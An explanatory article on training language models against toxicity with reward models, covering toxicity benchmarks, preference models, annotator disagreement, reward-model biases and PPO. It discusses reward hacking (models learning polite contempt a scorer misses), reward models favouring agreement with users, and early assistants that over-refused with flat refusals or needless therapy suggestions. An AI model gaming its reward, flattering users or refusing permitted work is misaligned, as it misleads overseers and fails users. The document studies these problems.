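# Training language models against toxicity with reward models, and the risk of reward hacking

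## Toxic text from language models and the places where it can be filtered

Reward-based toxicity training is a way to make a language model less likely to write rude, disrespectful or hateful text. Developers have the model write many outputs, score each one with a second model trained on human judgments, and then adjust the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most people first encountered through ChatGPT. The training improves the scores, but it is harder to establish whether the text also improves and whether any improvement carries over to conditions outside training.

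### How a model comes to write insults

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text it starts from is called the prompt, and the text it adds is the continuation. Researchers who train such a model with rewards call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the continuation.

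The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts each next token better. This procedure doesn't separate text that people would want from text they wouldn't. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has only been pretrained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied the right name, then continued as if writing a web page, with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009. Such a model will likewise often continue with an insult when an opening tends to lead to one on the web.

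The abuse can be a small part of the training text. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, examined the roughly eight million documents that OpenAI had collected from links on Reddit to train GPT-2, an early model. An automatic classifier rated 4.3% of them toxic, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive Reddit communities. At least 40,000 of the documents had appeared on a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and another 4,000 on a white-nationalist forum that it had banned.

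### What counts as toxic, and how researchers measure it

The classifier in that study was Perspective API, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that has for years been the usual way to measure toxicity in this research. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The tool gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which expresses its confidence that people would call the text toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that the score doesn't measure severity, so a text's scoring 0.7 rather than 0.5 doesn't mean that it is nastier.

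Welbl and colleagues note that people disagree about what is toxic, depending on their background and the context they imagine, for instance when they judge sarcasm or angry political speech. They also note that the definition leaves out harms that appear only across many outputs, such as a tendency to cast one group in worse roles than another. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) go further and judge that the tool was never fit for the central role it acquired, but the historical toxicity figures still depend on it.

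To measure how readily a model produces toxic text, Gehman and colleagues took sentences from an open copy of GPT-2's training text, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity score, and cut each sentence in half. The first halves became RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 prompts, of which some 22,000 are toxic in themselves. A model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and the classifier scores them all. Because the model draws its tokens at random, the 25 differ. Writing s₁ to s₂₅ for the scores on one prompt, the two standard measures are:

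- Expected maximum toxicity: the average, over all prompts, of max(s₁, …, s₂₅).
- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which max(s₁, …, s₂₅) is at least 0.5.

On toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 and a toxicity probability of 0.88, meaning that for 88% of these prompts, at least one of the 25 continuations was probably toxic. Harmless prompts gave 0.51 and 0.48, which was perhaps more worrying. GPT-3 is more than a thousand times larger but scored about the same on the toxic prompts, at 0.75 and 0.87. Gehman and colleagues raised GPT-2's toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 0.48 to 0.77 by continuing its pretraining on toxic documents only.

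Both measures take the worst of 25 attempts, so they are a poor guide to what a user would typically get. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) had GPT-2 continue each harmless prompt once, and about 4.2% of the continuations scored above 0.5. The two results are closer than they look. If every prompt carried the same 4.2% risk on each attempt, 25 attempts would produce something toxic for about two thirds of the prompts (1 − 0.958²⁵ ≈ 0.66). If some prompts were riskier than others, the toxic continuations would cluster on fewer prompts, and that share would fall towards the measured 0.48.

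These models are old, but newer models that have only been pretrained still tend to produce toxic text. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) reports an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84 on toxic prompts for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.56 for the version that Meta trained further as an assistant. The study is small and uses a different selection of prompts, so the 0.84 does not show that Llama is worse than GPT-2. Leading commercial models now rarely produce open hatred. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within the company's policy on hate in 98.2% of cases, on prompts that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty and with the outer safeguards switched off. This measure differs from Perspective's, and policy violations are a narrower category than rudeness.

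### Where a toxicity score can act

A developer can use a toxicity score to filter the training data, filter the finished outputs, or compute a reward for the model during training. Filtering the data means removing high-scoring documents before training.

Output filtering checks what a model writes without changing the model. Welbl and colleagues had their own model write up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping as soon as a separate classifier gave one a toxicity score below 0.01. If none scored that low, they kept the lowest-scoring one. The toxicity probability fell from 0.87 to 0.31 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.05 on harmless ones. Cruder filters reduce toxicity much less. When Gehman and colleagues barred GPT-2 from using any word on a list of slurs and profanities, the toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell only from 0.88 to 0.81, since a sentence can be insulting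 without containing any word on the list.

DExperts is a more elaborate relative of output filtering that intervenes at every token. It raises the probability of tokens that are likely under a small model trained on inoffensive comments, and lowers the probability of tokens that are likely under a similar model trained on toxic comments. Surana and colleagues found that with DExperts none of GPT-2's continuations of the standard prompts scored 0.5 or higher, but each continuation took about two seconds to generate instead of 0.2.

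Using the score as a reward changes the model itself. The policy writes responses, a reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that the tokens in high-scoring responses become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. A model trained this way to avoid toxic text doesn't need a separate filter that adds seconds to each reply, and the training still has some effect when someone downloads the model and runs it without the developer's safeguards.

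A scorer's mistakes can do more harm in reward training than in an output filter. Suppose a scorer reliably catches slurs but passes polite contempt, such as a calm, grammatical sentence claiming that some ethnic group is poor because it does not value education. An output filter with this flaw lets such sentences through about as often as the model would have written them anyway, or slightly more often if it picks the best of several candidates. In reward training, if polite contempt scores better than open abuse, each round makes it more likely relative to open abuse, and the model learns the scorer's error. The flaw is also harder to correct after reward training, because the model's parameters need further training, whereas an engineer can replace an output filter in an afternoon.

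Developers use all of these at once. OpenAI describes running safety classifiers on GPT-5.6's training data, safety training the model, and placing further classifiers around the finished product. For the model's successor, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits changes ranging from what the pretraining data contains to how outputs are graded in reinforcement learning. So a low rate of hateful output from a commercial model is not, on its own, evidence about what reward training achieved.

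### The gamed score and the shallow change

Training raises a number called the proxy reward, which stands in for a goal that nobody can compute directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\*(x, y) for how well a response y to a prompt x serves what the developers want, and r̃(x, y) for the score that training uses. The difference r\* − r̃ is the proxy gap. Some gap is unavoidable because a single number has to summarise tone, truthfulness, context and much else, so responses of very different quality can receive the same score. Optimisation searches through those responses. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

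Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the goal. Wang and colleagues use the term only for cases in which the true objective gets worse as the score rises. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) also includes cases in which the score rises and quality fails to improve. The wider definition suits toxicity better, because a model that has replaced slurs with polite contempt may be no more harmful than before, and possibly slightly less, yet much of the rise in its score reflects no change that anyone wanted. The term does not imply that the model intends to cheat, since an update rule that favours whatever scores well is enough to cause reward hacking.

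Superficial compliance is a broader label that covers both outputs that score well but contain toxicity the scorer doesn't measure, and toxic behaviour that returns when conditions change. These are different failures, and treating evidence for one as evidence for the other causes much confusion.

If a language model earned high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model, its high-scoring outputs still contain toxicity that a careful reader would find. Researchers can therefore check for this by having people, or a classifier that wasn't used in training, rate the same outputs.

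If the change to the model was shallow, toxicity did fall on the prompts that researchers tried, and human readers would agree with the score. But toxicity returns with a different kind of prompt, or after further training for an unrelated purpose. Researchers can check for this by applying the same measure under those new conditions. A better scorer is the obvious remedy for a gamed score, but it does not help by itself here, because the original scorer scored the text it received correctly.

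*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear case of later training weakening models' restraint about toxic language. It compares instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, with versions trained further to reason step by step. On 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, average toxicity by Perspective's scores was 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models and 41.9% for those further trained on worked examples of reasoning. Telling the latter to avoid toxic language reduced their average only to 40.9%. A gamed score is a poor explanation for the rise, because the same classifier scored both groups, and it scored only their final answers, not their reasoning. The instruction-tuned models owed their restraint to several kinds of training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the lost restraint had come from a reward model.

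A model that can still recognise or produce toxic text has not necessarily failed. Surana and colleagues distinguish methods that suppress toxic output from methods that edit a model's parameters to remove the knowledge behind it. Removal may seem more thorough, but much useful work depends on that knowledge. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which Hartmann and colleagues discuss as possible replacements for Perspective API, are themselves language models, and they could not moderate text without knowing what a slur is. Welbl and colleagues cite work that uses a model's own recognition of toxic text to steer it away from writing any. Translation requires a model to produce such text as well as recognise it. A translation of a threatening letter for a court should keep the threat, though a toxicity classifier would give a softened version a better score.

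## How a reward model learns from people what to penalise

A reward model learns its standards from human judgments, which researchers collect in two forms. They can show people one comment, ask whether it is toxic, and train a toxicity classifier on the labels. Or they can show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a preference model on the choices. Both models turn text into a number, but the numbers mean different things, and people's disagreements and habits affect them in different ways.

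### Scoring one comment at a time

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, built a classifier and used it as the reward for training GPT-2. They started from 1,804,874 comments on a public discussion platform, which Jigsaw had released in 2019 together with the share of raters who called each comment toxic. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, and as non-toxic only if none did. This left 144,334 toxic comments and 1,264,764 non-toxic ones. Some raters, but fewer than half, had called the remaining comments toxic. These roughly 396,000 comments, more than a fifth of the total, were not used to teach the classifier to tell toxic from non-toxic. Sarcasm and veiled insults are presumably more common among these disputed comments.

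The classifier is built on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters that converts a text into a list of numbers. A small extra layer turns the list into a probability p that the text is toxic. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a toxic comment and −log(1 − p) for a non-toxic one. For a toxic comment, the loss falls from 1.61 at p = 0.2 to 0.11 at p = 0.9. The training algorithm computes how each parameter affects the loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch of comments.

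Classifiers trained this way have a known tendency to give high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mention Muslims, Black people or other groups that are frequent targets of abuse. Used as a reward, such a classifier would push a language model to avoid mentioning these groups at all. Faal and colleagues therefore trained the same network on five more tasks: naming the type of toxicity, and identifying any gender, religion, race or sexual orientation that the comment mentions. They hoped that a network that has to represent a mention of Muslims separately would be less likely to treat it as a sign of toxicity. Only the toxicity output served as the reward, positive for non-toxic text and negative for toxic text.

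After the reward training, GPT-2's toxicity probability fell from 0.70 to 0.04 on 2,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and from 0.23 to 0.005 on 2,000 harmless prompts. (The starting figures are lower than those of Gehman and colleagues, who used many more prompts and drew 25 continuations per prompt instead of 20.) Perspective API scored the continuations, so the result doesn't depend on the classifier that supplied the reward. Human readers would still have been a stronger check, because Jigsaw both runs Perspective and released the comments used to train the reward classifier, so the two classifiers may well make the same mistakes.

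A scorer can also learn from the disputed comments. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) studied one that predicts a rating y between 0 and 1, with the loss λ(r̂ − y)², where r̂ is the prediction. It trains on every beginning of a comment as well as on the whole, so that it can judge a sentence while a language model is still writing it. The weight λ is larger for longer beginnings. Under a squared loss, the best single prediction for texts with mixed ratings is the average of those ratings, so minority objections affect the prediction.

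Troshin and colleagues also measured how complicated the learned scores were. They arranged the scores in a table with a row for every possible beginning, a column for every possible next token, and a reward in each cell. The rank of the table is roughly the number of separate patterns needed to reproduce it. For the Jigsaw comments, fewer than 256 patterns were enough to reproduce the table with a small error, although it has a column for every token in the vocabulary. This is partly because many beginnings occur only once in the data, so most cells are empty and simple patterns can fill them without contradicting the data. In an idealised case in the paper, giving each token one fixed reward, regardless of what comes before it, is enough to fit the data.

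A scorer that mostly counts bad words could therefore do quite well on comments like these. Troshin and colleagues also describe a rule that no such scorer could learn. The rule allows some pairings of first name and surname and blocks others, so neither name alone determines whether a pairing is allowed. Polite contempt is closer to this kind of rule, because each word is harmless and the insult lies in the combination.

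### Scoring one answer against another

Developers of chat assistants want a single score that covers usefulness as well as toxicity, so a toxicity label isn't enough. They usually start from a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, which produces the next-token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. This number, r(x, y), is the reward for response y to prompt x. The training data record only which of two responses a person chose, not what r should be for either.

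The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcomes of paired contests, connects the choice to the scores. Writing y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, it gives the probability that a person makes this choice as

P = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a larger lead gives a probability closer to 1. The loss for the pair is −log P, so training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the choices people made.

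Suppose a user asks for a message to a colleague whose report is late. One draft asks when the report will be ready, and the other calls the colleague a useless idiot. The annotator chooses the polite draft, but the untrained reward model gives it 0.2 and the insulting draft 0.8. The difference is −0.6, so the model assigns a probability of 0.35 to the annotator's choice, and the loss is 1.04. The slope of the loss is −0.65 for the polite draft's score and +0.65 for the insulting draft's, so training pushes the first score up and the second down. Later in training, the scores might be 1.5 and −0.5. The probability is then 0.88, the loss is 0.13, and the size of each slope has fallen to 0.12, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by this margin has little further effect on training.

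The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both would change nothing, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) therefore shifted the scores for their InstructGPT models so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero.

Because a preference model learns from differences between responses, it can also learn to give the higher score to an unacceptable response. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that year, reports that both responses were unsafe in 35% of the company's safety comparisons, so the preferred response was only the less bad of the two. Both were safe in 47%, and a safe response beat an unsafe one in the remaining 18%.

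### InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2

OpenAI built InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on human feedback. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so it yields many comparisons for little work, but the pairs overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses.

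OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, even when a request might be harmful, and the toxicity results reflect this. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. Without that instruction it had no advantage, and when instructed to produce toxic text it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Human raters agreed with Perspective about the first two conditions, so there is little sign that InstructGPT was gaming the score. The reward model had learned to score instruction-following highly, and InstructGPT's toxicity depended on what the instruction asked for. The least toxic model in the comparison had been trained only to imitate answers written by annotators, with no reward training. Raters also liked it least, perhaps because its continuations were very short or broken.

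For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and picked the better response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response, which Anthropic then treated as the worse of the two. This produced about 44,000 comparisons for harmlessness and 118,000 for helpfulness. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant.

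The resulting preference model gave lower scores to chatbot replies that annotators on a separate project had marked as harmful. Crowdworkers also found that assistants trained on both kinds of data were much less harmful than those trained on helpfulness data alone. But these tests cover harm in general, not just toxic language.

Because workers were asked to choose the worse response, the conversations deteriorated by design, and after the opening turn the data contained hardly any examples of a good reply to a hostile user. A flat refusal was enough to score well, and some early versions of the assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers pick the best response instead, so that a model could learn to explain what is wrong with a request, or even talk the user out of it.

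Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict within the score. A preference model trained only on helpfulness did far worse than the 50% expected by chance on the harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. Each model had therefore learned something that was systematically wrong for the other goal, most likely that engaging with a request is better, in the helpfulness model, and that declining it is better, in the harmlessness model. Training on a mixture largely fixed this, especially in large models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, a preference model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% in accuracy on helpfulness, while one with 52 billion lost 1.5%. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can apply a different standard to each.

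Even with a good mixture of comparisons, the reward model gives each response a single score, so usefulness can make up for rudeness. Developers set this trade-off only indirectly, through how many comparisons of each kind they collect and how heavily they weight them.

Meta responded to the conflict by training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, using more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own plus public data. Its annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose. For clearer preferences, the loss required a wider gap between the scores, because a margin m was subtracted from the gap: −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m). In the example of the late report, the scores of 1.5 and −0.5 gave a loss of 0.13. With a margin of 1, the loss would be 0.31, so training would keep pushing the two scores apart. Meta also left out every pair in which the annotator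 had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the written safety guidelines took precedence over the annotator's preference.

Using separate reward models for safety and helpfulness made little difference on safety. On Meta's own safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with the annotators 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The gap was wider on the helpfulness comparisons, where the safety model agreed 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%. Each model still scored above chance on the other's comparisons, probably because Meta had trained both on some of each kind of data.

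A more important difference was between easy and hard pairs. The safety model agreed with annotators 94.3% of the time when they had called one response "significantly better", but only 55.3% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure, which is little better than guessing. A slur paired with a courteous reply is an easy pair, while two civil answers, one of them faintly contemptuous, would more likely be a hard one.

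### How disagreement enters the score

People often disagree about these comparisons. OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, on a task where random answers would agree 50% of the time.

When people disagree about which response is better, the Bradley-Terry loss narrows the gap between the two scores. If 73 people out of 100 choose one response, the loss is lowest when σ of the difference is 0.73, which is a difference of about 1. If 95 people choose it, the best difference is about 2.9. This is sensible when everyone is slightly unsure. But the same difference of 1 could come from 73 people who see nothing wrong with a joke and 27 who belong to the group it mocks and find it vicious. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases from the difference alone, and a language model trained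 against its scores will favour the joke.

In practice, a reward model's training data rarely records how annotators disagree about a particular pair. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by one contractor to save money, so differences of opinion showed up only as inconsistency between similar pairs. They recognised the problem and suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgments of annotators from that group might deserve more weight. They also tested how much the score depended on the people they had hired. Reward models trained on labels from four fifths of the annotators predicted those annotators' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. This small drop is only partly reassuring, because all the annotators had passed the same screening test and most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

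### Written rules and model graders

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and reading abuse all day is unpleasant, so developers have handed part of the judging to language models. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early and influential example, kept human comparisons for helpfulness. For harmlessness, it replaced the crowdworkers with a language model that compared responses using a short list of written principles, the "constitution".

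*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes an example of the instructions such a judge may receive. The instruction tells the judge to act as an expert rater of harmful responses and consider whether the response is offensive or discriminatory, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without due care. The judge must then give a single yes or no covering all of these criteria. A racial slur and an overconfident tip about medication would both get a yes, so a reward computed from that answer would treat them alike.

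A written rule against toxicity is easy to update. A developer who notices that polite contempt is going unpenalised can add a sentence about it to the instruction, whereas a preference model would need thousands of new comparisons. Some early evidence also suggested that models could judge about as well as crowdworkers. On roughly 320 samples, Anthropic's largest preference model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

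But writing the rule down doesn't guarantee that the judge will apply it the way the people who wrote it would. In 2023, when Meta simply asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers, GPT-4 matched the annotators on 58.1% of the safety comparisons, against 64.5% for the trained safety model. Judges have improved a lot since then, though none can get close to 100% on pairs that people are unsure about.

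Wang and colleagues argue that using a model as the judge moves the proxy gap without closing it. The reward reflects that model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots and linguistic biases, and a policy can learn to produce whatever the model scores highly. They also discuss rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right. These leave less room for opinion, but there is no comparable test for toxicity. A program can check a response for banned words, but the word filter's small effect on GPT-2 showed that this catches little.

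### What else raises the score

A preference model learns to favour whatever tends to accompany human approval, whether or not the developers intended it. On one of Anthropic's test questions, about how American presidential elections work, the preference model strongly favoured a fluent, detailed but subtly wrong answer over a better one that admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, ICML 2026) looked for such habits in five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the rankings. To test for a bias against hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers to factual and mathematical questions. When the correct answer had this preface and the wrong one didn't, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

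An older reward model gave long-winded correct answers an unearned advantage over wrong ones. Several newer models did the opposite, scoring correct answers lower for being wordy. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the well-known preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

The models also rewarded agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. All five gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models, whatever its content.

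None of these tests involved toxic text, but they matter for toxicity training because the reward is a single total, so a contemptuous answer can offset its penalty by sounding confident. The bias towards agreement is more worrying. If it carries over from factual questions to opinions, a model would earn a higher reward for joining in when a user sneers at some group and asks for a second opinion.

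Fein and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. The reward model condenses a response into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. The researchers collect pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted feature, such as the same answer with and without hedging. They average h over each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for hedging. For every new response they remove the part of h that lies along p:

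h_new = h − (p · h)p.

For example, suppose h is (3, 4) and the score is half the first number plus the second, which gives 5.5. If hedging lies along the first number, then p is (1, 0). Removing the hedging component turns h into (0, 4) and lowers the score to 4. The corrected score doesn't depend on the first number.

The method worked for length and hedging, and for some models it also reduced a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list. In the older model, the correlation between score and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. With all the corrections applied together, average accuracy on that benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues had decided in advance to tolerate a loss of up to five points, which is generous, as about five points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

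The correction failed for agreement with the user. Removing the direction for agreement made the reward models less likely to endorse users' mistakes, but also less likely to agree with users who were right. The features that mark flattery apparently overlap with those that mark a correct answer. Toxicity might present the same problem, since a report of an insult can contain the same words as the insult, but Fein and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't train any language model against the corrected scores. In their closest test, the reward models picked the best of 64 candidate answers to mathematics problems, and the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

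A reward model may also be less accurate on some varieties of English than on others. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They converted the prompts and both responses in 1,843 comparisons from a standard benchmark into African American Language, using rules that speakers had checked. All 17 models were less accurate on the converted text, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

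The models must have become worse at telling the good response from the bad one when both were in the dialect. A general penalty on the dialect would not by itself explain this result, because it would apply equally to both responses and cancel out when the formula takes the difference between their scores. In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly preferred a refusal in the mainstream version, but when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?" it preferred the response that gave a PIN.

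Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the same response in the two varieties, with mixed results. With the converted texts, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, most of them by a wide margin. With 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated themselves, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher and nine scored African American Language significantly higher. Both tests have weaknesses. The human-written texts were mostly social media posts, which the researchers had to score without a prompt, whereas reward models normally score a response to a prompt. Student speakers of the dialect rated one of the two sets of conversion rules 4.7 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.0 for sounding natural. Some of the apparent bias, and perhaps some of the lost accuracy, could therefore be due to stilted wording.

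Mire and colleagues think the lower accuracy is partly due to how little African American Language the preference datasets contain. More data might restore the accuracy, but it would not settle which replies the models should reward. Given a prompt in the dialect, all 17 models scored a reply in mainstream English above the same reply in the dialect. A study that Mire and colleagues cite found that speakers of African American Language trusted a chatbot less when it used their dialect, so this preference may not be prejudice, even though it looks like it. The annotators who compare replies decide for everyone which ones the models should reward, usually without being asked to.

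## How the score is used to change what the model writes

Developers can generate several outputs and keep the one the reward model scores highest, which leaves the language model unchanged. They can also train the language model until it usually produces high-scoring outputs. Most of the toxicity experiments from 2022 and 2023 did this with an algorithm called PPO. A later method, DPO, needs no separate reward model. All three methods make high-scoring text more likely, but they differ in how large that effect can be and in what the developer has to train.

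### Keeping the best of several outputs

In best-of-n sampling, the model independently writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Welbl and colleagues' output filter was a variant that could stop before generating all n responses.

Each extra response takes as much computation to generate as the last but helps less, a trade-off that *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) tries to manage. Suppose that 30% of a model's responses to some prompt are toxic and that the scorer always recognises them. The user then sees toxic text 30% of the time with one response, 9% with two and 0.8% with four, so going from four to eight lowers the figure by less than one percentage point. On a harder prompt, where 90% of the responses are toxic, all four are toxic 66% of the time, and it takes 22 responses to bring the figure below 10%.

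If u is the probability that the model writes something scoring lower than a given response, and no two responses tie, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, a response with u = 1/2 becomes half as likely, and the highest-scoring response becomes four times as likely. The multiplier never exceeds n, so a response that the model almost never writes stays rare.

The usual measure of such a shift is the KL divergence. It is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. For best-of-n it works out as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64. (The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural.)

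### Training the model with PPO

Training the model on the score is difficult. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) note in *Quark* that toxicity detectors score whole texts and give no feedback on individual tokens. The model also generates text by sampling discrete tokens, so developers can't directly compute how each parameter affects the score, as they can with an ordinary training loss. Reinforcement learning works around these problems by trial and error.

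Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that researchers have most often used for this. Developers keep a frozen copy of the language model from before reward training, called the reference model, π_ref. The policy π starts out identical to it. Training then tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses y to the training prompts x. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

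Faal and colleagues, whose BERT-based reward classifier cut GPT-2's toxicity so sharply, describe their training in enough detail to follow a single step:

1. The policy continues a batch of prompts, writing up to 20 tokens for each.
2. The classifier scores each continuation, and the algorithm subtracts β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). They started with β = 0.1. If a continuation scores 3 but is now about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as likely as it was under the reference model, its reward is 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.
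3. The policy continues the same prompt again, this time always taking its most probable token. The reward for this default continuation serves as a baseline. If the baseline is 0.5, the sampled continuation has an advantage of 1.5.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in continuations with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. PPO limits the size of the change: once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 10% in the favoured direction within the step, moving it further brings no benefit.
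5. If the KL divergence is above a target, β goes up by as much as 1%. If it is below the target, β goes down.

Faal and colleagues set a target of 18 nats for the KL divergence from the reference model. Spread over 20 tokens, this lets the policy make each token it writes about two and a half times as likely, on average, as the reference model would. Best-of-n would need roughly 180 million candidates to move as far. The penalty still mattered, because when they removed it, the continuations broke down into non-toxic but meaningless repeated fragments such as "prec prec prec".

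Implementations differ mainly in the baseline. Many use a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from the text written so far. GRPO, a newer relative of PPO, has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. *Text Detoxification* (2025) used GRPO to train a model that rewrites toxic messages. The reward combined low toxicity with similarity in meaning to the original, because a model rewarded only for low toxicity could score well by replacing every insult with an unrelated polite remark.

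Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but PPO also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can produce worse results in RLHF than a less accurate one. For example, if a reward model gives a rude reply 0.50 and a kind one 0.51, best-of-n always picks the kind reply, but the advantages are so small that PPO barely changes the policy.

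### The policy that training aims for

The PPO objective has an exact solution, which shows what the training would produce if it worked perfectly. For a single prompt, both terms are sums over every possible response:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Because r equals β log exp(r/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

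The expression π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) isn't yet a set of probabilities, because it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total over all responses, Z(x), gives a proper policy:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting this back in leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π\*(·|x)).

The policy does not affect the first part. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) goes through this proof line by line. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a way of updating beliefs, in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π\* is the prior updated on that evidence.

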